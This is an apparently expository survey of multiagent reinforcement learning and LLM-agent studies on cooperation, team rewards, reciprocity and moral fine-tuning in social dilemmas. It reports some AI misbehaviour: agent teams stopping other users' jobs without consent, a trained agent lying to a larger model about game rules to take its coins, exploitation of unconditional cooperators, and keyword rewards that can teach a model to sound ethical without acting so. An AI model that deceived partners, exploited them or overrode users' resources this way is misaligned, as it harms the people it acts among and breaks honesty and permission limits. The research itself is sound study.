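In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), 30 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. Each agent received its team's average payoff as its reward. It could see its partner's team but not its partner's identity.

With five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. At b = 2 they defected against everyone else, as we would expect from agents that give outsiders no weight, but at b = 5 they learned to cooperate with outsiders too.

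The agents' reward gave them no immediate reason to cooperate with outsiders, since doing so lowers their team's total reward by 1 and benefits only another team. A follow-up paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), suggests that rewarding encounters with teammates taught the agents to favour cooperation generally. The loss from helping an outsider was also hard to detect, because when six agents share it, each one's reward falls by only 0.17. If this explanation is right, the cooperation with outsiders was a by-product of imprecise learning, and agents that learned more accurately might stop doing it.

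The original study also divided six agents in Cleanup into teams. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six. In the single team, four agents usually cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When the six were split into smaller teams, usually two cleaned and four picked. But with three teams of two, this meant that one team did no cleaning and relied on the others' work.

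### Teams that change from game to game

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) split the agents into random groups in every training episode and gave each agent random weights on its own reward and those of its group. Agents saw these weights only with noise, and the amount of noise varied. An agent often had to infer from another's behaviour whether it was a friend. For testing, Baker removed the noise and the shared rewards, so each agent received only its own reward.

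In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random groups cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected. Learning to reciprocate depended on uncertainty. Agents never learned it when teammates shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew who was on whose team.

Baker also built a survival game called Oasis, in which three agents can attack one another and there is enough food for only two. Selfishly trained agents died often, with the deaths spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with random groups and uncertainty died less and earned more on average, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent. The other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept it away from the food.

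The average improved because the agents had learned to cooperate, but one of them ended up worse off. During testing, no agent's reward included anyone else's, so the rewards didn't specify whom to exclude. The agents had learned in training to form groups, and because there was only enough food for two, any pair benefited from excluding another agent. Baker considers the Oasis results preliminary and notes that agents with fixed teams controlled the food more reliably.

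### One agent for each user

Language-model agents can have narrow objectives without any special reward because each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams of agents that each served one user. The researchers tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios across four environments. They set the agents' goals through instructions and did no training.

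In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. These are the average results, as a percentage of the best achievable value:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64 | 32 |
| One agent per user, able to talk | 30 | 12 |
| One agent per user, unable to talk | 7 | 2 |

Teams of GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 teams did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 teams never did. Episodes with these takeovers usually had higher total scores than those without, even though the takeovers look like what a narrow welfare sum would produce. An agent may have stopped a less important job to make room for a more important one, as a coordinator might also have done.

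In another environment, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request that affected the others, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

Much of the gap came from poor coordination rather than from whose interests the agents served. Often the agent placing the order hadn't yet received the message containing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the episodes unchanged. In a third environment, a fully booked clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, even though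 each agent still worked for one patient.

The remedy for the shared budget was to add a team lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise the total value of completed work. This widened the welfare sum, but only for the lead. Teams with a lead always did better than those without one. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator.

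### How selection can favour hostility to outsiders

OpenAI's designers chose the negative weight on opponents in the reward. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how a similar combination of favoring one's own group and opposing others could have evolved in people. They define parochial altruism as hostility to other groups that benefits an individual's own group at a cost to that individual.

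Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for their group to share. Tolerant people gain from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups. Altruism and parochialism therefore both lower an individual's payoff. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight.

The simulation in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) starts with 20 groups of 26 tolerant non-altruists. In each generation, groups meet in pairs. A meeting is more likely to be hostile when either group has fewer tolerant members. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.

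If fighters make up 70% of one group and 40% of the other, a hostile meeting has a 30% chance of leading to war. The stronger group then wins 65% of the time, and the rest are draws. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. A defeated group also loses 75% of its survivors (2.5 times the difference in the share of fighters), and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

The population was usually either peaceful or warlike. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population each generation. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread alone. Fighters did worse than if they had stayed out, but groups with many fighters replaced groups with few.

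This depends on groups staying different from one another. Larger groups and more migration made them more alike, which reduced both war and parochial altruism. Heavier losses among the defeated had the opposite effect. The model doesn't show that people have such genes, and Choi and Bowles say that drawing conclusions about behaviour today would require adding cultural learning to it.

Some AI training has a related structure. In Capture the Flag, for example, selection depended on how often an agent's team won. If teams kept the same members and training replaced whole losing teams, selection could favour agents that sacrifice for their teammates and are hostile to everyone else. Group-specific spite could arise this way.

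### Counting outsiders, and what it costs

Counting everyone equally removes the incentive to guard the well, but makes learning harder. When an agent in a group of n earns a point that the group shares equally, its reward rises by 1/n, while the other members' rewards keep fluctuating. If those fluctuations are independent and similar in size, the experience needed to detect the effect of one action grows in proportion to n − 1. A group of 100 would need about 33 times as much as a group of four. Giving each agent the total instead of the average doesn't help, because it enlarges the fluctuations along with the signal.

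*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proved that the information in a shared average reward shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Some sharing still helps, because it rewards an agent for work, such as cleaning, that benefits only others. In the paper's experiments, groups of two to four did best. In a Cleanup group of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch of river.

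Keeping some weight on an agent's own reward can reduce this problem. In the follow-up study by Radke and colleagues, six Cleanup agents with a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on everyone's average earned 33% more than agents with all their weight on the average. The extra incentive led four agents, rather than two, to pick apples, and rewards remained fairly equal.

A small weight on outsiders' reward is easier to learn from but prevents less harm. If team A's agent maximises its own team's reward plus w times team B's, it shares the well only when w is above one half. In general, a weight of w deters harm only when outsiders would lose more than 1/w times what the group gains. At w = 0.1, a group would still choose an action that gains it 1 unit and makes outsiders lose 9.

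Averaging can also make the weight on each agent's reward smaller than the weight on the group's average. Suppose 25 agents form five equal teams, and each agent puts a weight of 0.8 on its team's average reward and 0.2 on the average reward of all 25. A teammate's reward then has a weight of 0.8/5 + 0.2/25 = 0.168, which is 21 times the weight of 0.2/25 = 0.008 on the reward of an agent on another team.

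A group that counts everyone's rewards is also easier to exploit by a group that counts only its own members'. If team A always shares the well, team B can guard it against team A whenever it likes without losing access later. Baker raises a related concern that agents that meet only cooperators in training have no experience of defection, so how they will respond to it is uncertain. Training in random groups gives agents that experience, though in Oasis the agents also learned to exclude one another.

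Another possibility is to change the teams often and hide who belongs to which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with teams, cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average reward by (b − c)/2, where c is the cost of cooperating, while cooperating with an outsider loses c. If a fraction ν of partners are teammates and the agent can't recognise them, Radke and colleagues show that cooperating with everyone is at least as good as defecting when

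ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With c = 1, at least a third of partners must be teammates if b is 5, and two-thirds if b is 2. The experiment didn't test hidden membership, because agents could see their partners' teams. Hiding membership also has a drawback, since an agent that can't tell outsiders from teammates can't stop cooperating with the outsiders who exploit it.

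## Language models trained on the sum of everyone's rewards

An agent that counts everyone's reward equally has no reason to harm anyone, but it may also have no reason to defend itself. Researchers found this problem in small networks before they trained language models on summed rewards.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, mixed a partner's reward into an agent's own:

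Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = ½ it weights both rewards equally, which gives it the same incentives as the sum.

In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together earn 2 each, and a player who forages earns 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets hurt and loses, say, 2. A selfish player then does better by hunting only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. Early in training, partners act almost at random, so neither player can expect that, and both learn to forage. With α = ½, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because leaving a partner to hunt alone now counts as a loss too.

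One prosocial player can be enough to get both players hunting, because once it hunts regularly, its selfish partner earns more by joining in. In the simplest experiments, making one of the two agents prosocial worked almost as well as making both so. With five agents that all played one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence, but it helped a great deal when it was at the centre of a network and the other four played only with it.

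In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner gains nothing by cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent with α = ½ values being exploited at 2, the average of 0 and 4, and mutual defection at 1. It therefore keeps cooperating with a defector, earning 0 while the defector earns 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned of this and recommended conditionally cooperative strategies for social dilemmas.

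### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues trained language models in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The third game, Trust-and-Split, hides the values and lets the players talk. A round goes like this:

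1. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1.
2. The players send one message each. They can tell the truth about their hands or bluff.
3. Both claim a number of coins at the same time.
4. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims.
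5. Both players see the hands and the claims, so any lie comes out before the next round.

If the player with the winning hand always takes all the coins, that player earns 100 in each round and the other earns nothing. Since the hands vary, each player averages 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Cooperating means giving up coins in this round and trusting the other player to do the same later.

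As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained on their own reward all ended up playing greedily in the two bargaining games. The Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before falling back, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Talking didn't prevent greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

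### Harmless and exploitable

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of both players' rewards. When two of these agents played Trust-and-Split together, each earned 49.9 per round, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6.

An agent that claimed every coin when it had the winning hand and none when it had the losing one would have earned 25 against a greedy partner. The summed-reward agents must therefore have sometimes claimed too few coins even when the coins were worth more to them.

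Retaliation would have reduced the summed reward that these agents had learned to maximise. The two players together earned 68.1 a round, compared with 55 when both are greedy. Retaliating might still have raised the sum later by getting the other player to cooperate, but the agents had no chance to learn that because their training partners were copies with the same reward and had no incentive to exploit them.

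Suppose two users each choose which agent to send into this game. If the other user sends a summed-reward agent, a greedy agent earns 50.6 and a summed-reward agent earns 49.9. If the other user sends a greedy agent, they earn 27.5 and 17.5. The users therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. Their incentive to send a greedy agent comes mainly from fear of being exploited (10 points a round) and very little from greed (0.7 points).

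### Changing the learning rule instead of the reward

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, left each agent's reward alone and changed how the agent learns from it. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the agent does after taking it than it would have expected to. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

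Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, and Bₜ is its partner's. The bracket is a sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with older ones weighted less, so it is positive when recent rounds have gone well for the agent. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose sharing lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent did better than expected by 1 in each of the two previous rounds, the bracket is 1.71 and the whole expression is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.71 = 2.08, so training makes sharing more likely even though it lowers the agent's own reward. If the agent did worse than expected by 1 in both rounds, the expression is −4.08, and training discourages sharing more strongly than the loss of 1 alone would.

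The extra term comes from assuming that the partner more often picks actions that bring it higher returns. An agent can then encourage helpful behaviour by making sure the partner does well afterwards, and discourage harmful behaviour by making sure the partner does badly. The weight on the partner's outcome changes sign with the agent's recent experience, whereas a summed reward fixes that weight in advance.

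Small networks trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against selfish agents, which exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected.

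Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models, using GRPO and comparing games that started from the same random seed. They also had each agent play half of its games against earlier versions of itself. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named on the left:

| | Against greedy | Against summed-reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
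| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed-reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment scores 1.3 points less than a greedy agent when the partner is greedy, but 11.6 points more when the partner also uses Advantage Alignment. For users choosing between these two agents, this turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which Advantage Alignment is the better choice once about a tenth of the other users have picked it. That fraction is rough because the average scores vary a good deal between training runs.

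A selfish learner can't exploit these agents much either. When Piche and colleagues froze them and trained a new agent against them on its own reward, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 set to use little reasoning, learned to exploit it. The trained agent sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up the coins.

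### Where the method fails

Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and the average of 41.6 includes them. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the text deteriorated and the agents stopped following the required format. Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down in all three attempts, though the settings weren't tuned for it.

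The table also shows Advantage Alignment agents earning more than the unconditional cooperators they play with, 44.9 to 37.1. The failed runs could explain this gap. If the agents in those runs exploited cooperators as fully as ordinary greedy agents do, the agents earned about 43 to the cooperators' 44 in the other six runs. In Split No-Comm, the agents earned 134 to the cooperators' 102.7, and the same adjustment leaves about 131 to 114, so the failed runs can't explain the whole gap there. The agents still train on their own reward, which gives them an incentive to take more from a partner that never retaliates.

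Language models without this training can do this too. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a model's estimates as it reasoned through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one game, its probability of defecting rose sharply once it had concluded that its opponent always cooperated.

When β, the weight on the added term, was too large, agents learned to increase the term by doing badly themselves, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The method also requires access to the partner's advantages during training but not afterward. A developer has this access in self-play but wouldn't have it for a competitor's model.

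### What retaliation requires

In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment claimed the coins after its partner had been greedy, then returned to sharing when the partner did, as an agent trying to deter greed would. But the learning rule that produced this behaviour for a time favours actions because they are bad for the partner. Removing every negative weight on others' outcomes would prevent spite, and would also remove this way of learning to retaliate.

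The rule also doesn't track what each agent did. The bracket contains only the agent's own results, so bad luck can make the weight negative as easily as a partner's greed can. With two players, the partner is at least the most likely cause. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups in which the same bracket multiplies every other agent's advantage, so a loss caused by one of them counts against all of them. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), where agents see only their own rewards, studies only two-player games, partly because a player in such games knows whom to punish.

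Retaliation can also leave both players worse off if neither forgives. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models cut their cooperation sharply after a betrayal and often finished near mutual defection. Models trained mainly to follow instructions adjusted much less to what their partners did. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games.

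### Rules that make cooperation pay

Another approach leaves both the reward and the training alone and changes the rules of the game. Tewolde and colleagues told the six models in their comparison to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, with and without such rules. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common:

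| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no added rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with records of their past games and their partners' | 0.23 | not tested |
| New partners, with records of their own past games only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
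| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these rules can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though repeated games must be likely enough to continue. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the rules don't guarantee cooperation. The models did worst when partners changed. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record.

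Selection normally removes unconditional cooperators. In the single games, it eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated, because exploiting others no longer earned more. But somebody has to enforce a contract, and a mediator needs the power to act for those who delegate to it.

### Large anonymous groups

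Selection has the opposite effect when agents can't tell one another apart. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies for three group games and turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for strategies that serve the group, and half for selfish ones. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

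The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this, with welfare measured from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: group-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
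| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the reason is that a player in a large anonymous group can punish a free-rider only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone. Contributors also get back less as the group grows. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 is doubled and shared equally, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings lead other users to copy them.

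In the collective risk game, unconditional cooperation fails in another way. Everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes, and further contributions are wasted. The group-minded strategies often contributed when enough others already had. Willis and colleagues point out that a player could then defect without losing the benefit, which gave users more reason to switch to selfish strategies.

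### Cooperation that spreads by argument

A cooperative agent may also change what the agents around it do. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each move and then vote. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger model's arguments for cooperating. One of these trained "seed" agents among four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time.

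Much of the effect came from the seeds' arguments. When a single seed could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation reached only 38%. After the researchers replaced three of the seeds with untrained agents, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the original level. However, the untrained agents could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been continuing a run of good outcomes rather than acting on a norm they had adopted.

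Hsing and colleagues removed retaliatory reasoning from the training data and kept examples that favoured cooperation whatever the other team did. Training on this data makes a seed persuasive to its teammates but leaves its team open to exploitation. Some rounds count for up to ten times as much as others, so a team that always cooperates against one that always defects finishes with −150 points, while its opponent gets 150. If both teams always defect, each finishes with −75. The study's welfare measure is the sum of the two teams' scores, so the first result (0) counts as better than the second (−150).

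A seed can also persuade other models to defect. When one trained to argue for defection was placed among untrained Llama models, their cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%.

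## Moral rewards for fine-tuning language-model agents

A designer can reward an agent for following a rule instead of for the total points the players earn. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, compared these two approaches by fine-tuning a small language model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their "deontological" reward penalises breaking a rule, and their "utilitarian" reward is the sum of both players' points.

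### Four rewards for one game

The game has the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1), and the model trained on one of four rewards:

| Reward | What the agent receives each round |
|---|---|
| Game payoff | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Payoff plus norm | Its own points, minus 3 if it breaks the same rule |

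A reply that was not one of the two permitted actions earned −6 under every reward.

As before, defecting earns a selfish agent 1 extra point in any single round, while an agent that counts both players' points always does better by cooperating. Under the payoff-plus-norm reward, an agent that defects after its partner cooperated gains 1 point but loses 3 to the penalty, while one that defects after its partner defected still gains 1. The agent therefore does best by copying its partner's last move (tit-for-tat), as it would with any penalty above 1. The deontological reward gives the agent no preference between cooperating and defecting once its partner has defected.

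Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave the model the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked which action would achieve the highest score. They never named the game, and they called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in its pretraining data. They trained it for 1,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. Its opponent was either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another copy of the model that was also learning. The results are averages over five random seeds.

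### What each agent learned

The agent trained on its own points learned to defect against tit-for-tat. A selfish player that looked ahead would have cooperated, since constant defection against tit-for-tat soon earns only 1 point per round, while cooperation earns 3. Training seems to have credited each move only with the points from the round in which it was made.

With the deontological reward, the agent quickly learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. It also cooperated more in general, although its reward did not encourage this. The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent.

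The agent rewarded for both payoff and the norm also kept the rule, but it cooperated only about half the time. Two tit-for-tat players with random starting moves would also cooperate about half the time. If they start with the same move, they keep repeating it, and if they start with different moves, they take turns defecting against each other. Neither cooperates right after the other defects, so they average 2 points a round instead of the 3 they could get by both cooperating.

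The utilitarian and payoff-plus-norm agents defected slightly more against another learning model. Moral rewards made a previously selfish agent more cooperative. The untrained model is a poor baseline for these results because it rarely gave a permitted answer, even when the prompt described a moral value to follow.

### Four other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents in four games they had not trained on, with new labels ("action3" and "action4") and an opponent that moved at random. These are the total points for both players. The last two columns assume that the opponent picks each action half the time:

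| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the agent cooperates | Average if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian agent almost always cooperated in every game. In Defective Coordination, cooperating produced an average total of 1 when defecting would have produced 4, so the agent had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

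Only this last game could have revealed the difference, because in the other four, always cooperating does at least as well as any other policy against a random opponent. The study scored agents by how far they fell short of the highest total possible in each game. An agent that always cooperates would reach 90% of that total in Chicken, 83% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 12.5% in Defective Coordination. This fits the reported results, which were best in Chicken, second best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the other three games. Each agent's choices stayed much the same across games, so the scores varied because of the payoffs.

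The deontological agent almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. This is less impressive in Defective Coordination, where the rule serves no purpose because "defecting" hurts nobody and both players earn the most by doing it.

### Labels and positions

Some of what the agents learned was tied to particular words. When Tennant and colleagues brought back the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish agent looked highly moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation. The agents trained with moral rewards looked less moral for the same reason.

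New labels didn't remove the problem entirely. The agents made similar choices when the researchers reversed either the rows or the columns of the payoff table. When the researchers reversed both, the selfish agents cooperated more than the moral ones, apparently because they were choosing by position in the table.

Other tests suggest the agents had learned something more general. They behaved much as before when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt gave no payoffs, as in a story about whether to clean a shared flat or wait for a flatmate to do it, their choices were closer to random, but the selfish agents still leaned towards defection and the deontological and utilitarian agents towards cooperation. This may partly reflect a habit of choosing the lower-numbered label, which stood for cooperation in both training and these tests.

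### The same kind of reward in larger models

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three larger models in the Prisoner's Dilemma on game payoffs combined with a moral reward for actions. He tested them on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, and on 30 stories in which the model chose what to do. The second score rates the chosen actions for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower is better:

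| Model | Correct moral judgements, untrained → trained | Fault score, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 78.0% → 66.5% | 0.048 → 0.035 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 81.0% → 83.0% | 0.050 → 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.5% → 63.0% | 0.086 → 0.065 |

The largest model acted slightly better after training but got 23 more questions wrong. Singh checked that its answers were still readable, so the training had changed its judgements. The 9-billion-parameter model acted slightly worse. Llama improved, but training it on game payoffs alone lowered its score almost as much, to 0.069, so the moral part of the reward may have contributed little to the improvement.

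All the fault scores started low, leaving little room for improvement. The benefit was clearer under pressure, where the trained 27-billion-parameter model complied much less with prompts that pushed it to act unethically.

### Which games teach something that carries over

In 2026, *Pedagogical Games* tested whether moral rewards in purely numerical games could change behaviour in unrelated interactive environments. The training contained no moral language. It reduced harmful actions in those environments by up to 35%, but only when the training games were repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's capability.

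Training on pairwise games of reciprocity did not generalise in this way, which is a problem for the earlier approach, since the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game of that kind. The pairwise training may have failed to generalise because a model can succeed in a two-player game with a simple rule about its partner's last move. In a public goods game, there is no single partner to copy and a contribution helps several others at once, so the model may learn something closer to a general concern about its effect on a group.

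Using public goods games doesn't guarantee a good result, though. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%.

Training on written arguments may carry over to new settings more easily than training on numerical rewards. Hsing and colleagues placed copies of their cooperative model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. They prompted 100 trained agents and 100 untrained agents to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and the untrained agents completed 21.6%. Because the trained agents had learned from written arguments, the result doesn't show that numerical rewards alone would work as well.

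### Rewarding moral reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) argue that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had generalised. They replaced the games with written two-option dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. An and Du used its choices as the correct answers for each framework.

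The researchers kept 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 119 of them and tested it on 50 others, with a separate model for each framework. The reward, which the model learned from using GRPO, had two parts:

- 3 for choosing the framework's answer, −1 for choosing the other one and −3 for an unclear choice.
- 0.3 for each of the framework's keywords in the reasoning, up to a total of 2.

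A model that chose wrongly but used many keywords could earn at most 1, while a correct choice with no keywords earned 3. Moral vocabulary therefore can't outweigh the right answer, but keywords that contribute nothing still raise the reward. Singh, who used another language model to score moral reasoning, warns that such rewards can teach a model to sound ethical without acting differently. He saw signs of this in a 2-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning scores hardly varied and so gave it little guidance on how to act.

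On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then fell. The virtue score started at 0.586 and never improved.

An and Du calculate these scores by passing each framework's raw score through a softmax, which makes the three add up to 1 and can greatly enlarge the gaps between them, so the results aren't percentages of correct choices. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, raw scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly the untrained model's results. The untrained model's apparently strong preference for virtue ethics could therefore come from a difference of about ten percentage points in the raw scores. An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas during training, which inflates the deontological model's result in particular.

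The test is broader than one on matrix games, but the training and test dilemmas came from the same collection, and Claude supplied the answers to both. A high score shows that Qwen learned to predict Claude's utilitarian choices in new dilemmas of a familiar type. It doesn't show how Qwen would act when it could gain by harming another agent.

### Imitating a modelled moral agent

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used no reward during training. They worked out what an ideal agent would do in 400 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, wrote out the reasoning, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce it. One version of the model imitated a purely selfish agent. The other imitated *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who partly follows Kant's principle of acting as you would want everyone to act. Its utility is

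U = (1 − κ) · (own payoff, given how the other is likely to play) + κ · (own payoff if the other used the same strategy)

Lu and colleagues set κ to ½. In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers the first payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. It raises the second from 1, when everyone defects, to 3, when everyone cooperates. Cooperation is therefore better when 2κ exceeds 1 − κ, or when κ is above one third. The formula does not include the other player's payoff.

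In their version of the game, one player moves first and the other responds. These are the average rates of cooperation over six sets of payoffs:

| | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, selfish training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, moral training | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral training changed how the model responds to payoffs, though it seems to have had little effect on these averages because GPT-4o already cooperated almost all the time. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. If second movers always exploited first movers, someone equally likely to be in either position would average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. In this version, the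 moral agent reciprocated cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the untrained model. When mutual cooperation gave 55 points or more, the moral agent always reciprocated.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines Kantian concern with Fehr–Schmidt envy and guilt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o behaved as if it had a guilt weight of 0.61, an envy weight of 0.04 and a Kantian weight (κ) of 0.05. Moral fine-tuning raised κ to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but left the guilt weight at 0.44 when the target was zero, so the agent combined the intended preferences with those the model already had. Prompting GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, without fine-tuning, didn't make its choices follow the payoffs consistently.

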